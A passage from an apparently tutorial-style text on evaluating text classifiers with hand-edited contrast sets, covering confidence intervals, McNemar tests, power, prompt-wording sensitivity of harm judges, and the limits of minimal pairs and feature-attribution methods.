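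The edits could still be detected after passing that check. On another dataset, Han and colleagues ran a control that scored each passage by its probability under a language model, without considering how the passages fit together. The control reached an AUROC of 0.997 because the replaced names looked out of place. Several of the systems they were testing scored about as high, and without the control those scores would have looked like proof that the systems followed the evidence.

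A bag-of-words model can legitimately do well on the replies in the medical set, because words like "tablets" often do indicate medical advice. Training it to tell original replies from edited ones is a more useful test. All four versions of a pivot must be on the same side of the train-test split, or the model can succeed by memorizing the pivot. If it still succeeds, the words it relies on most will show the writers' habits. Half the pivots start from each label, so these habits should not predict the correct answer over the whole set, but repeated phrases are still worth replacing.

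### Tag the edits and freeze the set

Whoever writes an edit should tag it at the same time. Useful tags for the medical set are the kind of advice (a medicine, a dose, the meaning of a symptom), whether the edit adds or removes it, and who wrote the edit. Gardner and colleagues recommend tagging in advance because the cause of an error is easy to misjudge once the results are in. Using their tags for the dataset about the order of events, they found that the system got 66.5% of the items right when the edit changed the order in which the events appeared, and 60.0% when it changed a word such as "before". A tag that applies to only five of the 40 pivots can suggest where to look next but can't support a comparison.

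Before anyone runs the classifier on the set, the builder should store a dated copy of the items, the labels, the scoring rule and the result that would count as a failure. Han and colleagues wrote down three hypotheses and their thresholds before scoring a confirmation set. Two met their criteria, including the hypothesis that a language-model judge reacts more to broken evidence than to the edits themselves. On a later set of 2,276 pairs from a different source, the judge no longer showed a clear difference, and the fixed criterion made that failure easy to recognise.

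The record should include the exact prompt and settings. Han and colleagues found that the judge's scores depended partly on which inputs shared a batch, so they advise keeping batches the same when comparing versions.

Freezing the set also means not using it to improve the classifier. If a developer sees the classifier fail on the ferry pivot and adds a line to the prompt about ignoring the user's symptoms, a higher score on the same 40 pivots may reflect only that correction. The developer can use the five practice pivots for such changes and run the frozen set once at the end. Anyone who has already tuned the classifier on the 40 needs new pivots, preferably edited by someone who hasn't seen the old ones.

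## What the number of test items allows one to conclude

In this section, a classifier passes a pivot if it labels all four versions correctly. Its score on 40 pivots is an estimate of its true pass rate, which is the share it would pass if the builder made an unlimited number of pivots in the same way. Another 40 pivots would probably give a slightly different score, and this variation is called sampling error. Sampling error concerns only pivots of the kind in the set, which may not represent the inputs the classifier receives in use.

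### When every pivot passes

The medical-advice classifier could pass all 40 pivots and still have a true failure rate above zero. If it fails a share π of all such pivots, it passes any one of them with probability 1 − π and all 40 with probability (1 − π)⁴⁰. With a failure rate of 2%, the probability of passing all 40 is 45%, so a perfect score is hardly evidence against that rate. With a failure rate of 10%, the probability is only 1.5%.

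The one-sided 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a perfect score has a probability of exactly 5%:

(1 − π)⁴⁰ = 0.05, so π = 1 − 0.05^(1/40) = 0.072

With no failures among 40 pivots, the builder can rule out failure rates above 7.2% at 95% confidence. The rule of three, a quick approximation, divides 3 by the number of pivots and gives 7.5%. A single failure would raise the exact bound to 11.3%, so one wrong label in the answer key can noticeably change the bound.

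*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) uses the same formula to plan small medical trials. In its example, up to 31% of patients who receive a cancer drug are expected to lose some hearing. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, the researchers can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, if a classifier fails on none of the pivots in a test set, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below 20% with 14 pivots, below 5% with 59, and below 1% with 299.

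### When some pivots fail

If the classifier passes 34 of the 40 pivots, its observed pass rate is 85%. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that should capture the true pass rate in 95% of repeated tests. The textbook formula is *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of pivots. Here it gives a range of 74% to 96%.

This method works badly on small sets because it assumes that scores follow a bell curve and that the observed rate gives a good estimate of their spread. For 38 passes out of 40, the interval runs from 88% to an impossible 102%. For 40 out of 40, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that the test proved the classifier perfect.

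Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested such intervals on simulated data for which they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, the textbook 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is as easy to compute. It includes every true rate that would make the observed score unsurprising, using the spread expected at that true rate instead of the spread estimated from the observed one. With *z* = 1.96, the formula is

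[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 34 passes out of 40, the interval is 0.819 ± 0.110, or about 71% to 93%. Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian interval, which starts by treating all true pass rates as equally likely and then updates on the passes and failures. The two methods perform about equally well for simple pass rates.

The next table shows how slowly precision improves. The interval only halves in width when the number of pivots quadruples.

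| Pivots | Upper bound on the failure rate if none fail | 95% interval for the pass rate if 85% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% | 64–95% |
| 40 | 7.2% | 71–93% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 77–91% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 79–89% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 83–87% |

### Dividing the set by type of edit

A builder who has tagged the edits can check which kind the classifier handles worst, but each group is smaller than the whole set, so its interval is wider. In the weakest cell of Srikanth and Rudinger's table, where the classifier got 21 of 50 items right, the interval runs from 29% to 56%. That is clearly below the 76% or more in the other cells, but the true rate could be under a third or over a half. If the medical set has ten pivots about doses and the classifier passes eight, the interval is 49% to 94%, which is too wide to support much of a conclusion.

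Singling out the lowest score among several groups can also mislead. Suppose the classifier's true pass rate is 85% for every kind of edit, and the builder divides the 40 pivots into four groups of ten. Each group has an 18% chance of scoring 70% or less, and the chance that at least one of the four does so is 55%, so the builder will probably find a weak spot that doesn't exist. The builder can check by writing new pivots of the suspect kind and testing those.

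### Why the pivot is the unit

The 160 items in the medical set provide less information than 160 unrelated items would. For example, if the classifier does not count seasickness tablets as a treatment, it will get both versions that recommend them wrong, and the second error will add no new information.

Suppose the classifier makes this kind of double error on six pivots and gets everything else right. Its accuracy is 148 out of 160, or 92.5%. The standard error, which measures the typical distance between an observed score and the true one, is 2.1 points if we treat the items as independent, but 2.8 points if we calculate it from the 40 pivots. The 160 items are then only as informative as about 87 independent ones.

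Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for groups of related items. Let *s* be an item's score (1 if right, 0 if wrong), *s̄* the average score and *n* the number of items:

clustered SE² = ordinary SE² + (1/*n*²) × the sum of (*sᵢ* − *s̄*)(*sⱼ* − *s̄*) over all ordered pairs of different items from the same group

The extra term is positive when answers to items in the same group tend to be right or wrong together. Including it raised the standard error of an Anthropic model's score from 0.44 to 1.34 points on DROP, which asks many questions about each paragraph, and from 0.86 to 1.62 points on MGSM, which contains the same maths problems in several languages.

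In contrast sets, the extra term can also be negative. The control that answers "yes" if either part has medical content gets three of the four versions right for every pivot. Its 75% accuracy therefore has no sampling error, but the ordinary formula gives a standard error of 3.4 points. The ordinary formula can thus overstate or understate a result's precision, depending on which fault the classifier has.

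Writing more edits for the same pivots is usually a poor way to gain precision. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, studied a small maths model on school problems made by varying templates. Scores on 100 problems from 100 templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only about half the time. To predict such losses, Qiu uses the design effect, which is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance:

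design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items in each group and ρ is the correlation between their scores. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the maths problems. At that value, going from five problems per template to ten reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. The correlation will differ for other tasks and classifiers, but ten new pivots generally improve precision more than ten new edits of old ones. The extra versions in the medical set make the pass rate only slightly more precise.

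The simplest way to handle the grouping is to score each pivot once, as passed or failed, and use the Wilson interval with *n* = 40. For other scores, such as accuracy over all items, the builder can resample whole pivots:

1. Draw 40 pivots at random from the set, allowing repeats.
2. Keep all four versions of each pivot drawn, and calculate the score.
3. Repeat this 10,000 times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores.

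*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions because paraphrases of one question are not independent. It also cites Messing's finding that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

Resampling needs a reasonable number of pivots. In Qiu's study, intervals made by resampling whole templates contained the true score 97% of the time with 50 templates, 93% with 20 and 85% with 10. If the classifier passes every pivot, every resample scores 100%, so the interval has zero width, as it does with the textbook method.

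### Comparing two classifiers

Suppose a developer tests two classifiers on the same 40 pivots. Classifier A passes 34 and classifier B passes 29, a difference of 12.5 percentage points.

| | B passes | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| **A passes** | 27 | 7 |
| **A fails** | 2 | 4 |

The exact McNemar test uses only the nine pivots on which the classifiers disagree. The other 31 don't favour either one. If A and B were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, equally likely to favour A or B. Nine tosses have 2⁹ = 512 possible sequences. B wins none of the tosses in one of these, exactly one in nine, and exactly two in 36. A result at least as bad for B as the observed one therefore has a probability of 46/512. Since A could equally have been the loser, the test doubles this:

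*p* = 2 × (1 + 9 + 36)/512 = 0.18

Equally good classifiers would produce a split at least this uneven 18% of the time, well above the conventional limit of 5%. The developer can't conclude that A is better, but also has no good evidence that the two classifiers are equal. A split of eight to one would have given *p* = 0.04.

The exact test is conservative. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated its error rate in 9,595 scenarios with no real difference between the two sides. On average, the test wrongly found a difference about 2% of the time, below the permitted 5%. They recommend the mid-*p* version, which subtracts the probability of the exact split observed, here 36/512. This gives *p* = 0.11, so the conclusion is the same. But for a split of seven to one, the exact test gives 0.07 and the mid-*p* version 0.04, so the developer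 should choose the test before looking at the results.

Testing both classifiers on the same pivots makes the comparison more precise, because both tend to fail on the difficult ones. Miller gives the standard error of the difference as

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2*r* × SE_A × SE_B)

where *r* is the correlation between the two sets of scores. In this example, pairing reduces the standard error from about 9 points to about 7. Publishing the result for each pivot lets others make this comparison later, which they can't do from the pass rates alone.

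McNemar's test can also compare one classifier's results on two versions of the same pivots. For example, it can show whether the medical classifier makes more errors after message edits than after reply edits.

### How likely a test is to find a real difference

The power of a test is the probability that it gives a significant result when a difference of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%. If the true rates equal those observed in the table above, so that A is 12.5 points better, the exact test on a new set of 40 pivots would give a significant result only about one time in four.

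Miller's formula estimates how many pivots a comparison needs. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, it is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *v*/δ²

where δ is the difference to be detected and *v* is the variance of the difference between the two classifiers' scores on a single pivot. When each score is 1 or 0, *v* is the share of pivots on which they disagree minus δ². With 22.5% disagreement and a difference of 12.5 points, the developer would need about 105 pivots.

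*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) shows that much larger sets can also be too small. In its worked example, a new model is 2 points more accurate than an old one, and both are right or both are wrong on 90% of items. A test with 500 items has a power of about 25%, meaning about a 25% chance of detecting the difference, and it takes 2,000 items to get close to 80%. If the models agreed on 97.5% of items instead, 500 would be enough, because less random disagreement would obscure the difference.

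Low power also makes significant results overstate the true difference. With 500 items, the differences that reach significance are on average 1.9 times the true one, because only unusually large differences pass the test. The same happens with the 40 pivots. If the classifiers disagree on nine of them, the exact test requires a split of at least eight to one, which is a gap of 17.5 points. If the true gap were 12.5 points, a developer who got a significant result would therefore overestimate it.

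Card and colleagues found this problem in published comparisons on WNLI, a 147-item test made from Winograd schemas. They estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 5.3 points for the test to have 80% power. The papers they surveyed claimed an average improvement of 1.7 points.

### Repeated runs of a prompted model

A prompted language model can give different answers to the same input. If the classifier does this, its score varies partly because of chance in the answers and partly because of which pivots were chosen. Running each item several times and averaging the results reduces only the variation from chance in the answers. In Miller's example, where the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, running each question twice instead of once reduces the total variance by a third, but no number of runs can reduce it by more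 than two thirds.

Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how much its answers vary, just to get steadier scores. Lowering it changes the system being tested and can turn an item the model gets right 60% of the time into one it always gets right. The differences between items then grow, and extra runs can't average them out.

### Variation between training runs

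A larger test set does not remove every source of variation in scores. When developers fine-tune a classifier, a number called the random seed affects its starting weights and the order in which it processes the training examples. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, trained several language models ten times each with different seeds and tested them on natural language inference. Scores on the ordinary SNLI and MultiNLI test sets hardly varied. On one diagnostic set about numerical reasoning, the best and worst runs were 10 points apart. On HANS, a template-built set that tests whether classifiers rely on shallow cues in sentence structure, the gap was 4 points.

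Zhou and colleagues traced this to items whose results change together. If *Cᵢ* is 1 when a trained model gets item *i* right and 0 otherwise, the variance of its accuracy over *N* items across seeds is

Var(accuracy) = (1/*N*²) × Σ Var(*Cᵢ*) + (2/*N*²) × Σ Cov(*Cᵢ*, *Cⱼ*), with the second sum over all pairs *i* < *j*

The variance term comes from each item flipping between right and wrong on its own, and it shrinks as the set grows. Items that flip together produce the covariance term, which may not shrink if the new items resemble the old ones. For BERT on the numerical set, the standard deviation across seeds was 3.76 points, but it would have been 0.33 if the items had varied independently. On MultiNLI, the figures were 0.24 and 0.18.

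The unstable sets mostly consist of sentences generated from rules or templates. In HANS, for example, many items share a structure and much of their vocabulary, so a small change in what the model has learned affects many of them at once. Scores were much steadier on the "hard" SNLI examples that Gururangan and colleagues selected, which were written by crowd workers. Scores on hand-edited pivots with varied wording should therefore be steadier than scores on template-built ones, though Zhou and colleagues did not test contrast sets like those of Gardner and colleagues.

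Whether one training run is enough depends on the claim. An operator deciding whether a particular classifier is safe to deploy only has to test that classifier. A researcher who claims that one training method produces better classifiers than another has to train several classifiers with each method, using different random seeds, and report the spread of their scores. Otherwise, if scores on the set vary widely between seeds, a 5-point improvement could be due to a lucky seed, even if the set has thousands of items and McNemar's test gives a very small *p*-value.

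### Variation between prompt wordings

Prompting an existing language model involves no training seed, but it does require choosing the prompt's wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how much this choice matters for a judge of harmful responses. Six language models each answered the 400 requests in HarmBench, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same answers under 12 prompts. The prompts were of four types, depending on whether they gave the judge an expert persona and whether they asked it to assess a response claim by claim. Zhang wrote three wordings of each type, all with the same definition of harm.

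The wording of the judge's system prompt made a large difference. With a prompt that began "Perform claim-level analysis of AI responses", the judge labelled 17.8% of DeepSeek V3's responses harmful. With another of the same type, which began "Decompose and evaluate AI responses", it labelled 35.1% harmful. Sampling error can't explain the gap, because the judge received the same responses both times. Adding requests would only have made the estimate of each rate more precise.

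Zhang reports an average swing of 10.8 points from rewording alone. For each of the six models, Zhang took the largest gap between any two wordings of the same type, then averaged the six gaps, which ranged from 2.1 points for GPT-4.1 to 20.1 for DeepSeek V3. A typical change of wording would therefore have a smaller effect than the average suggests.

Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text, where people may reasonably disagree about what counts as harmful. The harmful-response rate for those 100 requests varied by 39.6 points across the 12 prompts, but by at most 5.4 points in any other category. Prompt wording may therefore matter less when the task is precisely defined. Zhang had no human labels for the responses, so the study shows how much results differ between prompts but not which prompt is most accurate.

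The wording can also change which model looks safer. GLM-5 had a higher harmful-response rate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under some prompts and a lower rate under others. DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under all 12 prompts, so the large differences between models remained after the rewording.

For a prompted version of the medical classifier, the builder could write three equivalent prompts in advance, run each on the 40 pivots and report all three scores. Reporting only the best score would overstate how well the classifier works. The three runs produce 480 labels, but the sample is still 40 pivots, and three prompts are too few to represent every reasonable wording.

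### Finding a gross fault and ranking good classifiers

A few dozen pivots can be enough to detect a serious fault. Suppose a sound classifier fails 5% of pivots and a badly faulty one fails half. If the builder tests 20 pivots and rejects any classifier that fails at least five, the builder would wrongly reject the sound classifier 0.3% of the time and wrongly accept the faulty one 0.6% of the time. A classifier that reads only the user's message is easier to detect, because it fails every pivot.

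Estimating a failure rate takes many more pivots. The builder needs roughly 200 to measure a pass rate of about 85% to within 5 points, and more than 1,200 to measure it to within 2 points. If one classifier passes 95% of pivots, another passes 90% and they disagree on 10%, ranking them with 80% power takes about 300 pivots by Miller's formula. Writing two edits for each of those 300 pivots, at one to three minutes per edit, would take 10 to 30 hours, not counting the time to check the labels.

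## Whether a passed or failed test shows reliance

Suppose the medical-advice classifier answers "yes" to the ferry exchange, and "no" once "take seasickness tablets" becomes "join the queue". A researcher might draw any of three conclusions, each stronger than the one before:

- The classifier's answer changed after this edit.
- The classifier's answers generally depend on the assistant's reply.
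- The classifier uses the reply in the intended way, by checking whether it gives medical advice.

The test directly shows only that the answer changed, and if a prompted model's answers vary from run to run, the researcher needs several runs to establish even that. To claim that the classifier generally depends on the edited content, the researcher needs many pivots (original inputs) and some evidence that this content made the difference, since any change of wording might have had the same effect. To claim that the classifier uses medical advice as intended, the researcher also needs edits that separate the advice from the words that usually accompany it.

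### From a changed answer to dependence on a segment

Every edit changes the wording as well as the content, and language models often react to wording alone. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1% of its answers. The similar rates suggest that the gender swap changed answers because the model is unstable, not because it is biased by gender.

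Yang and colleagues recommend comparing each edit with a paraphrase that changes the same share of the text, because larger rewordings change more answers. On one question about whether patients could manage at home, Llama 3.1 8B changed 6% of its answers when a paraphrase altered 5% of the text and 14% when it altered 60%. When they repeated a study of medical triage, 14 of 24 comparisons showed a larger effect than reruns of the unedited prompt did, but 12 of those 14 showed no clear effect beyond that of a paraphrase, so reruns alone are not a sufficient control.

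Content can influence a classifier even if changing it flips no more answers than paraphrasing does. Flip rates exclude changes in confidence that leave the answer the same, and they count flips in both directions alike. In a test on 4,472 short biographies, Qwen3-32B had to choose between "professor" and "nurse". Swapping the person's gender changed the answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than paraphrasing did, but changing a biography from male to female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average. Some paraphrases may also alter the meaning slightly, which would make the comparison too strict.

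This control matters most when a label-preserving edit produces a low flip rate. If the medical classifier gives the correct new label after 90% of the edits to the reply and changes its answer after 14% of paraphrases, instability can't explain the result.

### From dependence to intended use

A classifier that answers "yes" whenever the reply contains a word like "tablets" would pass the ferry test. It depends on the reply, but not in the intended way. Two more edits would expose this. "The shop on board sells seasickness tablets" contains the word but recommends nothing, so the correct label is "no". "Stop taking them two days before you travel" contains no such word but is medical advice, so the correct label is "yes".

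Each new kind of edit eliminates one or more simple rules that the classifier might be following. A researcher can test the rules that seem likely, but others will always fit the results so far.

### What a pass can establish

Gardner and colleagues conclude that contrast sets "only have negative predictive power". A failure can show that a classifier mislabels inputs near a pivot, but a pass can't confirm that it labels them all correctly, because nobody can write and label every possible input near the pivot. The score on a contrast set is therefore an upper bound on how well the classifier does there.

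They answer their own objection by saying that every finite test shares this limit, including ordinary test sets and adversarial tests. Feng and colleagues make the same point about partial-input baselines, where a low score shows only that a dataset "is not broken in one specific way". Researchers also cannot list every way of cheating in advance. Feng and colleagues argue that if researchers could write down all the necessary tests, they would already have a set of rules that solves the task.

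A pass doesn't prove what a classifier relies on, but it can be good evidence against any fault that would have made the classifier fail. A classifier that reads only the user's message fails every medical pivot, so passing most of them practically rules that fault out. The same pass is no evidence against the classifier looking for drug words, because a classifier that did so would also have passed. A claim based on a pass is therefore most useful when it lists the control classifiers that failed the same set. Sampling error limits how low a failure rate a pass can exclude.

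### A pass after training on similar edits

Gardner and colleagues keep contrast sets out of the training data because training on edits made the same way could teach the model new shortcuts. In two cases described earlier, retraining on edits generated by a program raised test scores without showing that the classifier had learned to use the right segment.

Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, studied this problem with a method called inoculation. A researcher trains a failing model on some examples from the test's distribution and tests it again on others. If the score rises, researchers usually conclude that the original training data lacked such examples and that the model has now learned the skill. Rozen and colleagues objected that the model may have learned only patterns specific to the new dataset.

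They therefore made the training and test examples differ in controlled ways. In one task, the model had to reason about numbers, for example that "My marriage lasted more than 7 years" entails "My marriage lasted more than 2 years". A BERT model trained on one range of numbers generalised poorly to other ranges. Ordinary inoculation, which uses the same range in training and testing, might not have shown this. In a second task, on rephrasings such as "baked him a cake" and "baked a cake for him", the model handled complex test sentences only after training on a wide variety of complex sentences.

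*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Its judges received the log of an AI agent playing a text game and had to name the step where the agent went wrong. The benchmark's creators had inserted one error into each log, and their procedure left no written reasoning in the steps after it. As a result, the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 310 of 311 logs.

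GPT-4.1, without special training, found the faulty step in 58.8% of logs. Small Qwen models fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels found it in 99.7% to 100% of logs they had not trained on. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, which left the correct answer unchanged. The fine-tuned models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about 4. Before fine-tuning, one of the Qwen models lost only 4.5 points when the reasoning was added, so the added text was not especially confusing in itself.

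The fine-tuned judges moved at most 26 of 310 answers to the new last step with reasoning, and most of their wrong answers were elsewhere after the error. Counting only the answers that moved with the cue would have missed most of the judges' dependence on it, so Xu and Gao also measured the loss of accuracy.

### Other explanations for a failure

A classifier may fail an item because the test is faulty rather than because it relies on the wrong part of the input. The table uses the medical classifier as an example and lists four common explanations for a failure, with a check for each.

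| Other explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| The edited item has the wrong label | People who don't know the intended label classify it, and the researcher rescores the classifier on undisputed items |
| The edited text is unnatural | The researcher makes an equally awkward edit that keeps the label, and sees whether the classifier fails on that too |
| The edit changed two things | The researcher makes each change separately and compares both with a paraphrase of the same size |
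| The classifier can't do the task at all | The researcher pairs the same reply with a neutral message, such as "Any tips for the ferry?" |

Wrong labels are usually the easiest problem to find, because finding them takes only a second reader. Unnatural text is harder to judge, since an edited sentence can read fluently and still contradict another sentence. *Walk the Talk?*, a 2025 study of whether models explain their answers faithfully, uses an editing prompt that tells a language model to change one piece of information in a question, keep the rest, and then judge whether the new question is still coherent. A person should still read the results, because a model may overlook an inconsistency it has just created.

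An edit can also change two things at once. Replacing the user's "bad motion sickness" with "two bored children" removes an illness but also adds a family, and a classifier might react to the children. A second version that replaces the illness with a heavy suitcase would separate the effect of removing the illness from the effect of adding the children.

A model's lack of ability is easy to mistake for reliance on a shortcut. GPT-4.1 missed the faulty step in about 41% of Xu and Gao's logs, but moving the cue hardly affected it, so the cue does not explain its errors. It was probably not good enough at finding faulty steps. If the medical classifier fails on a reply paired with a neutral message, that suggests it doesn't recognise the advice. If it fails only when the user mentions an illness, the message is the likelier cause.

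A direct question can show whether a prompted model detected the edit. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and then asked "Is this patient male?" The two Llama models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases. Failure to detect the swap therefore could not explain why their triage decisions hardly changed.

For fine-tuned classifiers, inoculation (extra training on the same kind of example) is a rough check on a failed test. If the score doesn't improve, the model probably lacks the skill. If it does, the model may have learned either the skill or the pattern of the edits.

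These checks weaken Gardner and colleagues' contrast between passes and failures. A failure is strong evidence of misplaced reliance only after the researcher rules out the more ordinary explanations.

### Minimal pairs and ordinary behaviour

A fault that appears on test items can still be rare in normal use. Vamvas and Sennrich (2021) showed this for English-to-German translation systems in *On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation*. Tests of these systems often check whether they assign a higher probability to a correct translation than to a slightly altered, incorrect one.

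Vamvas and Sennrich tested for two errors that translation systems almost never make: replacing a noun with "Ding" ("thing") and using the genitive after prepositions that require the dative. They also tested for two known errors, dropping the negative prefix "un-" and leaving out a clause. For each error, they made one set of pairs from human translations and another from the output of commercial translation systems.

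The table shows how often small "distilled" models, trained to imitate larger ones, preferred the incorrect version.

| Error in the incorrect version | Pairs from human translations | Pairs from machine translations |
|---|---|---|
| "Ding" in place of a noun | 5.3% | 1.3% |
| Genitive in place of dative | 8.8% | 0.4% |
| Missing prefix "un-" | 21.7% | 6.1% |
| Missing clause | 28.7% | 13.7% |

Results on the human pairs suggest that the models sometimes make the first two errors, but the models' own translations hardly ever contain them. For example, one English sentence says that a committee wanted to vote on an appointment. The human translator wrote "Personalie", which the model gave such a low probability that the version with "Ding" scored higher. When the model translated the sentence itself, it used the ordinary word, "Ernennung". The test had compared two sentences that the model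 would never have produced.

Vamvas and Sennrich measured this mismatch as the average log-probability per token of the model's own translation minus that of the version the model preferred. For the "Ding" test, this difference averaged 2.5 with human translations and 0.7 with machine translations.

"On the Limits of Minimal Pairs in Contrastive Evaluation" concludes that minimal pairs can predict a model's general behaviour only if researchers have a good reason to expect the error and the test sentences resemble what the model handles in use. The paper recommends building the pairs from machine translations to predict what a system will write, and from human translations to test how it handles unusual text.

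Error rates may also be lower on machine translations because commercial systems often avoided the difficult constructions, which shrank the genitive set from 3,404 pairs to 635. Vamvas and Sennrich consider this selection desirable because their models avoid those constructions too. But they don't count how often their models drop prefixes or clauses in actual translations, so it is unclear which column is closer to the true rate for those errors.

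The result applies only in part to text classifiers. A translation system ranks two given sentences in the test but writes its own in use. A classifier receives a text and chooses a label in both settings, so a wrong label on an edited review is a real error rather than a side effect of a forced choice. The exception is a judge that normally reasons in writing before its verdict. If a test makes it answer in a single token, the score may not predict its usual behaviour. The 8-billion-parameter Llama judge in the crossed-rule test, for example, did far better when it could reason first.

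Both conditions still matter for classifiers. The edited text may differ from real inputs. For example, people may write the test replies for a classifier that will read only machine-written ones. And if any edit changes a few percent of a classifier's answers, a researcher who tests enough unlikely ideas will seem to confirm some of them. The researcher can measure this background rate by including one edit that is unlikely to matter, such as changing the day of the ferry trip.

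### How often the fault occurs in use

Even a perfectly labelled contrast set gives no estimate of how often a classifier fails in use, because someone chose the items. All 40 medical pivots, for example, contain a shortcut. Suppose the classifier wrongly answers "yes" in 30% of the cases where the user mentions an illness and the reply gives no medical advice. This fault causes wrong warnings in about 0.3% of all exchanges if such cases make up 1% of real traffic, and in 12% if they make up 40%. The operator can learn that share only from a sample of real exchanges. The calculation also assumes that the hand-picked items are as difficult as the real ones, so it is better to have people label the sample and count the errors directly.

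The mix of items can determine which of two systems looks better. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a simple word-based classifier on 163 failed agent runs. In 108 of these, the benchmark's creators had inserted the error, and in the other 55 the agent had made it on its own.

| System | Inserted errors found (of 108) | Natural errors found (of 55) | All errors found (of 163) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-based classifier | 71 | 11 | 82 |
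| GPT-4.1 | 52 | 30 | 82 |

The two systems tie only because about two-thirds of the errors are artificial. GPT-4.1 is clearly the better choice for a developer who wants to find natural errors, at least if the new runs resemble these. Task type may explain part of the difference, because all the coding failures in the set had inserted errors, while most of the failures in agentic tasks were natural.

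### Comparison with explanation methods

Researchers also study reliance without editing the input. Word-importance methods score each word's contribution to the classifier's output. Other methods alter the model's internal states, for instance by removing information about one concept, and measure how the output changes. Researchers can apply these methods to thousands of texts without writing any edits, so it would be useful to know whether the results predict how the classifier responds to edits.

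*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) uses human edits as the standard for judging such methods. Crowd workers took 2,299 restaurant reviews and changed what each review said about one of four aspects: food, service, ambiance or noise. For example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". The full collection has 15,089 texts. Five other workers labelled every aspect, and the majority label matched the goal of the edit 99% of the time. Five workers also rated each text from one to five stars.

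The classifier predicts the star rating, so all four aspects are legitimate evidence, and the aim is to measure how much each one affects the prediction. If *s*(*x*) is the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to the five ratings for a review *x*, and *x*′ is the edited review, the effect of the edit is *s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*). An explanation method has to predict this effect without access to the edited review. Its error is the average distance between the predicted and actual effects.

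Most methods did worse than a simple baseline. To predict the effect of making the food terrible, the baseline finds another original review with terrible food and the same labels for the other aspects, then compares the classifier's outputs on the two reviews. For a fine-tuned BERT, no method beat the baseline on any of the three distance measures, though INLP, which removes a concept from the model's internal states, tied with it at predicting the direction of the effect. The comparison was somewhat uneven because the baseline had access to the new label the edit was meant to produce, while several other methods, including INLP, did not.

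The edits also showed that BERT gave some aspects too much weight. Changing the service from bad to good raised the workers' ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but BERT's by 1.42. For food, the figures were close (1.84 and 1.90). BERT thus relies on the service and changes its rating in the right direction, but by too much.

Human edits are an imperfect standard, however. Many of the workers' edits rewrote much of the review, so the measured effects may include reactions to the new wording, as in the experiments by Yang and colleagues. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that human edits only approximate what a text would have been if the facts had been different. Instead, they had GPT-4o write job applications, medical posts and interviews from lists of facts. To make a counterfactual, they changed one fact, updated any others that depended on it, and had GPT-4o write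 the text again.

Explanation methods again did poorly against this standard. The best one ranked the effects of two changes in the right order 74% of the time, while random ordering should score about 50%. It used a model fine-tuned on the task to match each text with a similar one from the same GPT-4o-written collection. Having a language model edit the text scored 49%, and LEACE, a newer way to remove concepts from a model's internal states, scored 46% on the one dataset where it applied.

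Human edits, though, are better suited to testing which part of an input a classifier uses. In *LIBERTy*, changing an applicant's gender can also change their education, because the researchers' model of the world links the two. A classifier that uses only education would then appear to depend on gender. A contrast set avoids this by keeping education fixed.

A more basic problem with word-importance scores is that they may not predict how a model's output responds to a change in one feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that two popular methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, can do no better than random guessing at this. Both methods take the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline, such as a blank text, and divide it among the input's features. A high score for "tasty" therefore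 reflects a comparison with the baseline, and may not predict what happens when "tasty" is replaced with "terrible".

The theorem covers the worst case over a broad class of models, so the scores may still be informative about a particular classifier. But Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures in experiments on tabular data and images, and they recommend running the model directly on changed inputs, as a contrast-set test does.

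Current language models can also produce importance scores for their own decisions. For models that decide whether two records describe the same thing, *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compares the features a model rates as important with the changes it proposes to reverse its decision. The two agreed poorly for ChatGPT-5 and especially for Llama 3.1, but better for Claude 4.6. Even close agreement would be only weak evidence that the explanations are accurate, because both come from the same model.

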